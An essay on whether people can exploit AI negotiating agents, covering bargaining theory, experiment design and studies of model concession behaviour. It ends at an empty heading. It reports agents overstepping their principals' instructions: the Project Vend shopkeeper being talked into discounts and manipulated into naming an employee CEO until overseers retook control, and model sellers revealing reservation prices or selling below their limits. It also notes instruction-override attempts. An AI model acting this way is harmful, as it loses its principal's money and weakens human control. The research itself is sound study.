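# Human negotiators against language-model agents: can strategic people extract more from a deferential AI?

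## Bargaining terms and what it would mean to exploit an AI negotiator

A language-model agent is a large language model that negotiates on someone's behalf and chooses its own offers and words. Its principal is the person or firm it represents. Companies now use such agents to negotiate prices, supply contracts and discounts, often with people. Can a person who bargains strategically reliably get more from such an agent than from a human opponent? If so, is it because the agent makes concessions in a predictable way?

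A weak human negotiator loses an employer money on one person's deals, but a weak agent may be losing it in thousands of conversations at once, in much the same way each time, and customers talk to each other. FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* describes an early case in which the software firm Pactum said its technology had helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously, for an average saving of 3 percent. It would not take many unearned concessions to erase a saving that small. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that the AI company Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing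 the other side.

### One house, three prices

In *Language of Bargaining* (2023), Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues paid pairs of people to haggle over a house, using an exercise from negotiation courses. Both sides knew the list price was $240,000. The experimenters privately told the seller that the house was worth $225,000 to her and the buyer that it was worth $235,000 to him. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would still accept.

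In ordinary life, a reservation price usually comes from the party's BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Suppose a neighbour has already offered the seller 225,000. She can sell to the neighbour if the talks fail, so she has no reason to take less from anyone else. If the neighbour raises the offer to 229,000, the seller's reservation price rises too, even though the house hasn't changed.

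Any price between 225,000 and 235,000 dollars leaves both parties at least as well off as walking away. This range is the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). Its width, 10,000 dollars, is the surplus, the total gain that a deal creates. If the buyer's limit had been 220,000 dollars, there would be no ZOPA, and the right outcome would be no sale.

The agreed price determines how the buyer and seller split the surplus. If the seller's reservation price is *s*, the buyer's is *b* and they agree on a price *p*, the buyer gains *b − p* and the seller gains *p − s*. Each party's surplus share is its gain divided by the total, *b − s*, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

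| Agreed price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 228,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 230,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gap between 228,000 and 230,000 is less than one percent of the price of the house but a fifth of the total gain the buyer and seller were dividing, so researchers compare shares of that gain rather than prices or discounts.

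The deal in the top row leaves the seller no better off than no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) counts the end points as part of the ZOPA. *PieArena*, a negotiation benchmark (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), excludes them because a party with nothing to gain may reasonably walk away. A seller who accepts 224,000 has made a mistake under either definition.

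The three prices are not arbitrary. In the experiment by Heddaya and colleagues, people who could talk to each other agreed on 229,800 on average, almost exactly the midpoint. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) later used the same house sale in self-play, in which two copies of one model negotiate. Two small OpenAI models typically settled at 225,000, and another at 228,500.

Parties reach a price by changing their offers. If the buyer opens at 215,000, that offer may work as an anchor, an early number that pulls later offers towards it. If the seller then comes down from 240,000 to 236,000, she has made a concession of 4,000. Her concession pattern is how the size and timing of her concessions depend on the round and on what the buyer does. A buyer who could work out that pattern in advance would know when to wait for another concession.

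Haggling over price alone is distributive bargaining, in which the surplus is fixed and one party's gain is the other's loss. Integrative bargaining brings in more issues, so the surplus itself can grow. Suppose the seller would like to stay in the house until June, which is worth 3,000 dollars to her and would cost the buyer 1,000. Adding that to the contract raises the total gain from 10,000 to 12,000, whatever the price. If the seller takes 2,000 off the price in exchange for the June date, she has made a trade, but if she does it because the buyer asked twice, she has given the money away. A deferential agent is one that gives ground because someone asks or presses, and gets nothing in return.

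### What the agent is, and why it might give way

An agent is a language model with some software around it. The software gives the model its instructions and the conversation so far, and carries out some of its output as actions, such as sending a message, changing a price or accepting an offer. In *Project Vend*, a well-documented example from 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model could search the web, request restocking, keep notes, chat with customers on Slack and change prices at the checkout. The instructions that Anthropic published included a goal of making a profit and a warning that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but no minimum prices.

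An agent can also be the buyer. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a Claude agent with permission to spend up to 5 dollars on a present for itself offered 3 dollars for nineteen ping-pong balls. In the same message, it told the seller about the 5-dollar limit, which would be unusually accommodating for a human buyer.

AI negotiators may be exploitable because they are too friendly. Developers train these models as assistants, and a good assistant does what people ask. Anthropic speculated that this training had made its AI shopkeeper far too willing to grant requests for discounts. Its later report on the shop, *Project Vend* (2025), compared the agent's decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice."

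Training could produce this by a known route. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to endorse a user's mistaken belief. With light training, agreement increases if, among the answers the model would have given beforehand, those that agree with the mistaken user earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user. If raters like being agreed with, that is enough to tilt the reward towards agreement.

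It is unclear how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models through every stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning, where a model learns from sample answers, each already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. In one test, the user pushed back after the model correctly answered a maths or medical question. The finished models abandoned the correct answer in 43 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 59 to 78 percent before any assistant training.

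A firm that loses money on discounts will not care much which stage caused them. The bigger gap in the argument is that lowering a price differs from abandoning a correct answer. When a buyer insists that he can pay only 226,000, there is no correct answer to abandon, and sometimes he is telling the truth. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) offers agreeable training as a possible explanation for premature concession but does not test it.

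Some evidence from actual bargaining supports this. In *When Agents Meet*, a Salesforce study by Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026), AI buyers and sellers negotiated ten terms of a car purchase. Seller agents gave away the preferred models, colours and interiors while the final price moved by less than 1,000 dollars. When the researchers told the sellers what the buyer cared about most, which should have helped, the sellers did worse, and failed deals rose from 13 to 22 percent. The tests had no human buyers, so they show that agents trade badly but not that a person could profit from it.

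Agreeable people have a similar problem in distributive bargaining, but not in integrative bargaining, according to research by Barry and Friedman cited in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026). Vaccaro and Curhan also point out that a designer can set an agent's warmth and dominance separately, and that an agent keeps to its assigned manner under hostility or emotional appeals better than a person does. If they are right, designers can choose how soft an agent is. Assistant training also does not have to produce a weak negotiator. In the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus on average when haggling with trained business students over the price of a property.

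### Three tests for systematic extraction

A screenshot of a chatbot agreeing to something silly is weak evidence that strategic people systematically extract value from AI negotiators. That claim requires three things, any of which can fail while the other two hold. People must get more from the AI than people get from human opponents in the same position, the gain must recur across people and sessions, and their strategy must cause it.

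The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend* offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, and one of them asked whether this was wise when employees made up "99%" of the customers. That standing discount may well have been more generous than anything a human shopkeeper would offer, but employees were entitled to the same 25 percent whether they bargained hard or just said hello. The discount by itself therefore didn't reward strategy. The shop was charging too little, and a different price list would fix that.

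One good deal doesn't show that an AI negotiator can be exploited. The same agent once gave away a tungsten cube. Even if the recipient had won it with a clever plea that a human shopkeeper would have refused, the next person to make the same plea might pay full price, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Human bargaining is noisy as well. In the spoken negotiations that Heddaya and colleagues ran, agreed prices had a standard deviation of about 3,100 dollars, nearly a third of the surplus. A buyer who gets the house from an AI seller for 227,000 dollars has done no better than many buyers do against people.

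The last case is a strategy that works just as well on humans. Bergemann and colleagues cite an experiment by Galinsky and Mussweiler in which opening offers predicted final prices, and a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid less. Suppose a buyer opens low, waits, and brings an AI seller down from 230,000 to 228,000, raising his share from 0.5 to 0.7. The tactic caused the gain, and he can repeat it. If it also brings human sellers down by the same amount, he has learned a useful negotiating skill but has not found a weakness specific to the AI.

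These cases can also occur together and mislead a careless experimenter. Suppose a generous AI seller settles at $228,000 with anybody, while a human seller holds out for $230,000. With a tactic that takes $2,000 off either seller's price, a buyer pays the AI $226,000 and the human $228,000. The tactic works, and the buyer does better against the AI every time, but he would have the same $2,000 advantage against the AI without the tactic. The tactic would produce an advantage only if it worked better on the AI than on people. An experiment therefore has to vary the opponent and the strategy separately.

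### Bargaining pressure and overriding instructions

People also get things out of AI agents without haggling, by telling the model to ignore its owner's instructions or by posing as the owner. In the second phase of the office shop, a second AI agent was to serve as chief executive, and a staff member persuaded the shopkeeper agent that a large group of colleagues had voted on a name for the new executive. According to Anthropic, the shopkeeper then announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

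A buyer using bargaining pressure seeks a better price without trying to override the agent's instructions. The principal has authorised the agent to sell at any price above 225,000, and the buyer tries to find out how low it will go by making low offers, waiting, complaining, appealing to fairness, and mentioning another house down the road. Whether strategic people can beat AI negotiators is a question about this kind of pressure. Overriding instructions is a security problem, and an agent can handle one problem well and the other badly. In its first month, the shopkeeper refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions for making harmful substances, which Anthropic counted among its successes, but customers on Slack talked it into numerous discount codes over the same period.

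A negotiator can lie both in ordinary bargaining and in an attempt to override an AI agent's orders. A buyer who invents a rival offer is bluffing about his BATNA, an ordinary bargaining tactic that changes what the agent believes about the buyer. Shah and colleagues found made-up alternatives in 3 percent of the human negotiations and in 7 percent of those by OpenAI's o4-mini. A buyer who falsely writes that the seller's manager has already approved 226,000 is trying to override the agent's orders by lying about them.

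It is harder to classify a case where a buyer's pleading persuades the agent to sell at 224,000, below its limit. The sale breaks the agent's instructions, but the buyer argued only about the price, so the case counts as bargaining pressure. This can also happen without a human buyer. When Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with each other, most almost never accepted a deal worse than walking away, but ERNIE-4.5 respected its BATNA only 95 percent of the time.

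## How experiments compare AI opponents with human opponents

Researchers can have two people bargain with each other, a person with an AI agent, or two AI agents. Sessions between two people give the human baseline, which is the result a person gets against another person in the same role, with the same information and stakes. Pairing a person with an agent shows what customers could get out of a company's software. Two agents can bargain thousands of times overnight at little cost, which is useful for ranking models and studying how they make offers. Zhu and colleagues ran all three pairings and collected 167 sessions involving people and more than 25,000 between agents alone.

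Self-play costs little to run, but it cannot show that a person could exploit a model. Suppose two copies of a model negotiate over the house, with the same limits of 225,000 and 235,000 dollars as before. The seller opens at 235,000 and the buyer at 225,000, each moves 1,000 a round, and they meet at 230,000. Two copies of a more stubborn model that move only 100 a round also meet at 230,000, but much later. The two models are equally tough if judged by the final price, but a human buyer who stays at 225,000 for ten rounds gets the house at that price from the first model, while the second is still asking 234,000.

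A lopsided price in self-play is just as hard to interpret. The two small OpenAI models typically settled at 225,000 with their own copies, but we can't tell from the price alone whether they are weak sellers or tough buyers.

Comparing human pairs with AI pairs doesn't show how well people do against AI opponents. *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?* (Lin and Kraus, 2010) reviews negotiating programs tested on people, including one by Jonker and colleagues. When agents bargained only with agents and people only with people, the agents usually did better as buyers than the people did. But when Jonker's team put human buyers against agent sellers, the people did somewhat better than the agent buyers had. The team's explanation was that the people had forced the agents to concede more than the people themselves did.

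Even a study that includes all three pairings may not give them the same task. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the human pairs negotiated a job offer, while the students who negotiated a price with GPT-5 were selling a property. Those students never faced a human buyer in that scenario, so GPT-5's larger share doesn't show whether they would have done better against a human.

### Measuring the opponent and the strategy

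The remedy is to assign people at random to a human or an AI opponent in the same scenario and compare their surplus shares:

opponent effect = E[share against AI] − E[share against human]

E stands for the expected value, which researchers estimate by averaging over sessions.

Experimenters can sometimes calculate part of the human baseline instead of measuring it. When two people close a deal, their shares add up to 1, so if people play buyer and seller equally often, their average share in completed deals is exactly 0.5. Experimenters then need human pairs only to find out how often talks fail. If people play only one role, experimenters must also measure the average share, because human sellers might average 0.4 against human buyers in one scenario and 0.6 in another.

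To separate the effect of strategy from an agent's general generosity, the experimenters also have to assign a tactic at random, for instance by telling half the buyers to open at 215,000 and not to move for three rounds. That makes four groups, or cells, and the test is a difference in differences:

strategic exploitation = (strategy effect against AI) − (strategy effect against humans)

Here is an invented result, in buyers' shares:

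| Seller | Without the tactic | With the tactic | Strategy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| AI | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The difference in differences is 0.2. Buyers who don't use the tactic get the same from either seller, so a company that tested this agent on ordinary customers would find nothing wrong with it. By contrast, the AI seller from the earlier example, which charged everybody 2,000 dollars less, has an opponent effect of 0.2 and a difference in differences of zero.

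Random assignment matters because people who choose hard tactics for themselves may be better negotiators anyway. But Vaccaro and Curhan point out that people interpret the same instructions differently and change their behaviour in response to the other side. Some buyers will be too embarrassed to repeat an insulting offer to a person but willing to repeat it to a chatbot. The tactic would then look more effective against the AI partly because more people had used it there, so researchers should check the transcripts to see who used it. Also, if an agent already gives 0.9 of the surplus to anyone who asks and never sells below its limit, no tactic can add more than 0.1 to the buyer's share.

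### Deals that fail

Hard bargaining sometimes ends with no deal, and an average over completed deals leaves out these failures. Suppose buyers reach a deal in 95 percent of talks with human sellers and take 50 percent of the surplus in those deals. With AI sellers, they reach a deal in only 80 percent of talks but take 58 percent of the surplus when they do. Averaging only the completed deals makes buyers appear to do 8 percentage points better against the AI.

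A buyer whose talks fail gains nothing, so his share is zero. With the failures included, the averages are:

- against humans: 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475
- against AI: 0.80 × 0.58 = 0.464

The apparent gain has disappeared, and buyers are very slightly worse off with the AI. The AI's owner is much worse off, since the AI seller averages 0.80 × 0.42 = 0.336 in this example, compared with 0.475 for a human seller. Neither side received the missing surplus, so a company can lose a good deal of money on an agent even if its customers are not exploiting it.

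Some studies leave out negotiations that fail. In the property negotiations of Zhu and colleagues, 82 of 89 sessions ended in a deal, and the 68 sessions in the main analysis all came from those 82. If the 68 are typical, counting failures as zeros would lower the students' average from 39.7 percent to about 36.6, and GPT-5's from 60.3 to about 55.6. GPT-5 would still be ahead, but the two averages would no longer add up to 100.

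Deals outside the ZOPA can distort the average in the other direction. If an agent breaks its instructions and sells the house for 224,000, the buyer's share is 1.1, but at 100,000 it is 13.5, enough to noticeably raise the average of a hundred ordinary sessions. It is better to report the frequency of such sales separately from the average.

### How many sessions it takes

Bargaining results vary so much that small experiments miss effects a company would care about. To detect a difference *d* between two cells, when shares have a standard deviation of σ, an experiment needs about this many sessions per cell:

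n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and the 0.84 from 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a difference of 0.05, which is 500 dollars on the house, the formula gives 392 sessions per cell. A difference in differences combines the noise of four averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and each of the four cells needs 784 sessions. Half of those sessions take two people and half take one, so the experimenters must recruit 4,704 people if everyone bargains once.

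A standard deviation of 0.25 is a reasonable guess. Zhu and colleagues' confidence interval for completed property deals implies about 0.18, while the spoken house negotiations of Heddaya and colleagues had about 0.31. Failed talks raise the standard deviation. If completed deals have a standard deviation of 0.18 and talks fail as often as in the example above, the overall standard deviation is about 0.21 against humans and 0.28 against AI.

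Several human–agent experiments have used 25 sessions per cell. At that size, the smallest difference an experiment can detect with 80 percent power is about 0.20, so a null result could still occur even if the agent loses a tenth of the surplus to everyone who presses it for concessions.

Several rounds played by the same person provide less information than the same number played by different people. If 26 people play ten rounds each, the experimenters have 260 results, but these aren't independent, because a stubborn person is stubborn in all ten rounds. If stable differences between people account for a fifth of the variance, the 260 results carry about as much information as 93 independent ones.

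### Choices that change the answer

Researchers have to decide whether to tell people that they face an AI. Lin and Kraus cite an experiment by Sanfey with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. People rejected unfair offers from humans significantly more often than unfair offers from a computer. An experiment that discloses the AI therefore measures the combined effect of the agent's behaviour and people's attitude towards it. This combined effect is the relevant measure for a firm that tells customers they are dealing with a chatbot. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the agent the same and varying what they tell people about it.

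Experiments comparing human and AI opponents need to account for what each side earns. Without real payment, people may not bother to bargain hard, or may do so for fun when they wouldn't with their own money. The AI's earnings are easier to overlook. A human seller in a laboratory goes home with less money if the buyer pushes the price down, but when an AI seller earns less, nobody loses money unless the experimenters arrange it. A simple comparison therefore changes both the type of opponent and whether a person bears the loss. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) addressed this in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* by adding a condition in which the AI's earnings could go to another participant.

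Whether people earn more against AI or against humans can depend on the role they play. In the same experiment, people dividing 100 points earned an average of 56.3 against AI and 51.4 against humans when they made the first offer. When they moved second, they earned 36.7 against AI and 38.0 against humans. Testing only one role would have missed this reversal.

A fair comparison gives the agent the same reservation price, facts and goal as the human it replaces. An agent told only to make a profit is a different opponent from one given a floor of 225,000, and without a floor it isn't clear what the surplus is. The software around the model can also affect results. When Zhu and colleagues had models keep private notes on the offers and plan each turn, ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth place to seventh in their ranking for negotiations over several issues. A result labelled only "ERNIE-4.5" could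 refer to the model with or without the notes and planning.

In a single session, people have little time to find an agent's weaknesses. Repeated rounds let them learn, often against an agent that can't. The agent that Fu and colleagues used retained the offers made within a round but nothing from earlier rounds. This may resemble real deployments fairly well, since customers return and tell each other what worked, while the agent starts afresh. If the sample were large enough, I would trust a null result on exploitation from ten rounds more than one from a single encounter.

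The choice of participants also matters. Zhu and colleagues recruited business students at a single university, and cite research by Herbst and Schwarz which found that trained students do about as well as professional negotiators. But most people who ask a shop's chatbot for a discount are neither trained students nor professionals. Studies also need to describe the model precisely, because a provider can change the model behind a name that has no date. Five of the thirteen models in Zhu and colleagues' study had such names.

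### Programs that bargained with people before language models

Researchers tested people against negotiating programs long before those programs could hold a conversation, with mixed results. Lin and Kraus describe AutONA, which bargained over price and quantity. It wasn't aggressive enough, left many negotiations unfinished and at first did worse than the human players. After its designers adjusted its settings, it did about as well as the human players. Another program, QOAgent, reached more agreements than its human counterparts and scored higher. In some experiments, programs that stuck to the strategy recommended by game theory for rational players did badly because they repeated the same offer until people got frustrated and the talks collapsed.

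Lin and Kraus concluded that a program meant for bargaining with people must be tested with people, since other programs are a poor substitute. Such testing was laborious until platforms such as IAGO, the Interactive Arbitration Guide Online, let people bargain with an agent in a web browser, using offers, ready-made sentences and emoticons. Mell and Gratch (2017) used IAGO in *Grumpy & Pinocchio* to test four agents on 196 people, who knew they were facing an AI. The two sides had ten minutes to divide gold, iron, bananas and spices, and each point earned a ticket in a prize lottery. All four agents followed the same rules for making offers. Two were nice and two were nasty, and within each pair one answered questions about its preferences freely while the other shared information only in exchange for information.

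The nice agents lost to people more often. The guarded agents ran out of time more often, which left both sides with less. Both kinds of agent followed the same offer rules, so manner alone changed what people got. But the study had no human opponents, so it did not measure whether people get different results against AI than against other people. Mell and Gratch instead compared their results with earlier findings about people. In *Human-Like Agents for Repeated Negotiation*, Mell notes that people often behave similarly, but not identically, with agents and with other people.

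A competition on the same platform then compared agents from several universities, with 25 people facing each. In *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League*, Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2018) report that people liked a fair and friendly baseline agent best, but an aggressive agent scored 6.9 points more. The aggressive agent opened by demanding 90 percent of the value and conceded slowly. Another agent, which lied about its preferences, scored 9.6 points more than the baseline. It pretended to want the same items as its opponent, then "conceded" ones it hardly valued.

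### Stretching a small human sample

Having a model play the human buyer would make these experiments cheaper. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain why a good match with human results in one setting doesn't justify replacing people with a model in another. In the largest comparison they cite, of 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people, which is a problem when an experiment is testing whether an effect exists.

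In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose keeping human subjects as the gold standard and using a language model's predictions only to make the estimate more precise. Vaccaro and Curhan recommend this approach for negotiation research, with many AI–AI sessions and fewer involving people.

Suppose 200 people bargain with an AI seller and take an average share of 0.52. A model playing the same 200 buyers takes 0.62, so it overestimates by 0.10. The model then plays 2,000 more buyers from the same population and averages 0.60. Subtracting the known error gives an estimate of 0.50. The reason for going below 0.52 is that the model's results suggest the 200 people happened to be slightly better bargainers than the population they came from. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, give a more general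 form:

estimate = human average + λ × (model average for the large sample − model average for the human sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the 0.50 above. Analysts normally choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise. If the predictions are useless, λ ends up near zero and the estimate is close to the human average. To measure a tactic's effect, analysts calculate one estimate with the tactic and one without it, then subtract the second from the first.

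The number of human sessions saved depends on how well the model predicts individual results. If predicted and actual shares have a correlation of *r*, the number of sessions needed falls by a fraction of at most *r*². A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 392 sessions per cell to 294 at best, and a correlation of 0.3 only to 357. An example from van Loon and Kanopka shows a larger reduction. On a budget of 5,000 dollars, at 5 dollars per person and one cent per prediction, 1,000 people alone give a standard error of 0.0595. Using 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones lowers it to 0.0431, which would otherwise take about 1,900 people. But they generated the predictions by adding noise to the actual outcomes, so the correlations are high, roughly 0.64 and 0.77. Predicting which buyer will hold out for another 2,000 dollars is probably harder, and Hullman and colleagues warn that gains may be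 modest where behaviour varies a lot.

The correction is valid only if the human and simulated buyers represent the same population and if the same model and prompts produce both sets of predictions. A test of exploitation also needs people in all four cells, because a model that imitates buyers well against human sellers may imitate them badly against an AI. The method can estimate the effects only of tactics the experimenters included, so it can't measure a new tactic that customers discover until someone notices it.

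## How language models make concessions

Suppose the seller of the house opens at 235,000 dollars and is willing to come down to 225,000 over ten rounds. She can give up most of the 10,000 early, or a little each round, or almost nothing until the deadline. The classic description of this choice is a power-law curve that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings used in 1998 for automated negotiators. For a seller, it is:

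price = start − (start − limit) × t^(1/e)

Here *t* is the fraction of the time that has passed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and *e* controls when the seller concedes. With *e* = 1, she lowers her price by the same amount every round. The larger *e* is, the earlier her concessions come.

| Seller | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-conceding (e = 1/3) | 234,920 | 233,750 | 229,880 | 225,000 |
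| Steady (e = 1) | 233,000 | 230,000 | 227,000 | 225,000 |
| Early-conceding (e = 3) | 229,152 | 227,063 | 225,717 | 225,000 |

All three sellers end at the same price, but a buyer who loses patience in round 5 pays the late-conceding seller nearly 7,000 dollars more than the early-conceding one. Negotiation researchers call the early-conceding seller a "conceder" and the late-conceding one "boulware", after a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it offers to unions. Shah and colleagues reprint the formula with these two names swapped, which could mislead anyone who copies their settings.

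The power law depends only on time. The steady seller asks for $230,000 in round 5 even if the buyer has just offered $229,000 or $1. Real negotiators also react to each other's offers, so the curve describes only part of how they concede.

### An S-shaped curve and a rigidity index

People often hold firm for a while, move, and then hold firm again. The power law can't produce that shape, so Shah and colleagues replaced it with one based on the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1:

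y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c)

The offer in round *x* is *y*, and the other four letters describe the negotiator:

- *d* is the centre of the offers, halfway between the two levels where the curve flattens out.
- *b* is half the distance between those levels, so the offers run between d − b and d + b.
- *a* is the pace. A larger value squeezes the movement into fewer rounds, and a seller's *a* is negative because her offers fall.
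- *c* sets the timing. The offers move fastest in round c/a.

For example, a seller with *d* = 230,000, *b* = 5,000, *a* = −1 and *c* = −4 asks for 234,820 in round 2 and 233,808 in round 3. She then drops to 230,000 in round 4 and 226,192 in round 5. By round 6, she has almost stopped making concessions and asks for 225,180.

Burstiness is her top speed, |a| × b, which here is $5,000 a round. Shah and colleagues first rescale *a* and *b* so that the smallest value in their data becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. A burstiness of 0.5 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other negotiations in the same dataset.

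The Concession-Rigidity Index (CRI) measures how much of the time the negotiator spends more or less standing still:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a|T)

*T* is the number of rounds, and 1.32/|a| is the length of the fast stretch in the middle of the S. If the seller above bargains for eight rounds, her fast stretch takes up about a sixth of the negotiation and her index is 0.835. At a quarter of the pace, her index would be 0.34.

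The paper defines the index's fast stretch as the part above half the top speed, which would make the constant 1.76, but the 1.32 it uses fits a cut-off of two-thirds. This slip changes the index values but not the ranking of negotiators. The index also falls below zero when |a|T is less than 1.32, although the paper gives its range as 0 to 1. People and models in this study typically finished in five or six turns, so the paper fits each curve's four parameters to at most about six offers.

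A bigger problem is that the paper describes the index in two different ways. The formula measures how concentrated the movement is, but the results section describes the index as the fraction of turns in which a negotiator refuses to concede or repeats an offer. A seller who asks 235,000 eight times in a row is as rigid as possible under the second description. But her curve is a flat line with *b* = 0, so any value of *a* fits it equally well, and the formula could return almost any value.

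### Four small models sell a house

Shah and colleagues took the human house negotiations that Heddaya and colleagues had collected and ran 100 self-play negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models, with the same limits of 225,000 and 235,000 dollars. These are the typical results for sellers when the two sides could talk:

| Seller | Median price | Centre of offers (d) | Burstiness | CRI |
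|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 230,000 | 229,500 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228,500 | 227,500 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 226,300 | 226,500 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225,000 | 228,000 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225,000 | 227,000 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The human sellers and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same burstiness and rigidity, but the humans kept half the surplus and the model kept none. The shape of the model's concessions doesn't reveal why it did worse. A firm that wants to know whether its agent concedes too much would learn more from the prices it agrees to.

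The index is more seriously misleading for buyers. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer typically bought the house for 225,000, the best price it could get from a seller who kept to her limit. Its offers also centred on that price, so it probably started near there and stayed. The seller, another copy of the same model, was the compliant one. Shah and colleagues, however, read the buyer's rigidity score of 0.008 as a sign of over-compliance.

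The paper also calls *d* the "anchor" and in one place defines it as the opening offer. That definition can't be right, because *d* was 230,500 for human buyers and 229,500 for human sellers, which would mean the buyers opened higher than the sellers. The finding that every model's buyers anchored at 225,000 therefore means their offers centred there.

Sellers from three of the four models often told the buyer their reservation price early on, against instructions. This wasn't the main reason for the low prices, because GPT-4.1-nano's sellers did it and got the best price of the four models, while GPT-4o-mini's sellers did it less often and got a lower price. Friendly talk wasn't the main reason either, because limiting the negotiation to numbers changed no model's median price by more than $500.

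Shah and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to give one side or both more or less bargaining power. The strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and no hurry, while the weak one wanted to sell during a recession "come what may". The strong buyer was an investor with other options. The weak buyer had small children, an apartment and no other leads. With a description of the house included, the median prices were:

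| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232,500 | 232,500 | 230,000 | 233,800 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235,000 | 235,000 | 235,000 | 235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225,000 | 225,000 | 225,000 | 225,000 |
| o4-mini | 226,300 | 235,000 | 235,000 | 233,800 |

Two of the models did not adjust correctly for the seller's bargaining power. GPT-4.1-mini sensibly charged the desperate buyer more than the relaxed one, but did not distinguish between the sellers. With o4-mini, the seller in the recession got 8,700 dollars more than the seller with a queue of buyers.

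Describing the house and recent nearby sales in the prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's settlement prices more than bargaining power did. The model settled at 225,000 in every scenario without this information and between 230,000 and 233,800 with it.

The human data cover only the original scenario, so nobody knows how people would have handled the recession or the small children. The models also negotiated against copies of themselves rather than people. The printed prompts for strong and weak buyers give them a "target price" of 225,000, which is exactly the lowest price the seller would accept. A human buyer who didn't know that number might have settled well above it, although a seller that announces its lowest price would reveal it to a human buyer too.

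### Whether better models bargain better

Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability "does not improve with better models", but their evidence is weak. They tested only four small models from one company. The models also bargained over a price against copies of themselves, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so a better model could not raise the combined score.

Later studies paired models of different strength. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the marketplace where Claude agents traded employees' belongings, some agents ran on the larger Opus model and others on the smaller Haiku. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that, for the same item, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The difference was visible in the opening offers. An Opus agent asked $60 for a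 lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which weaker seller agents made up to 14 percent less profit than evenly matched ones.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the marketplace under more controlled conditions, with employees' agents trading books. The researchers reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

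In the broadest comparison, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer who knew the demand for a product had to agree on a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the flagships.

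Capability was a poorer guide to who got the larger share. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9 percent of the surplus, only slightly more than the 35.2 percent taken by the smaller GPT-5-mini. Shares did not follow capability across companies. Alibaba's Qwen flagship kept only 27 percent when it sold to other companies' flagships, while Google's Gemini kept 48 percent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results, although larger Gemini models tended to do better.

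So Shah and colleagues' conclusion is too strong. A better model from the same company will usually concede less, but a model that scores high on general benchmarks isn't necessarily a tough seller.

### The Yale tournament

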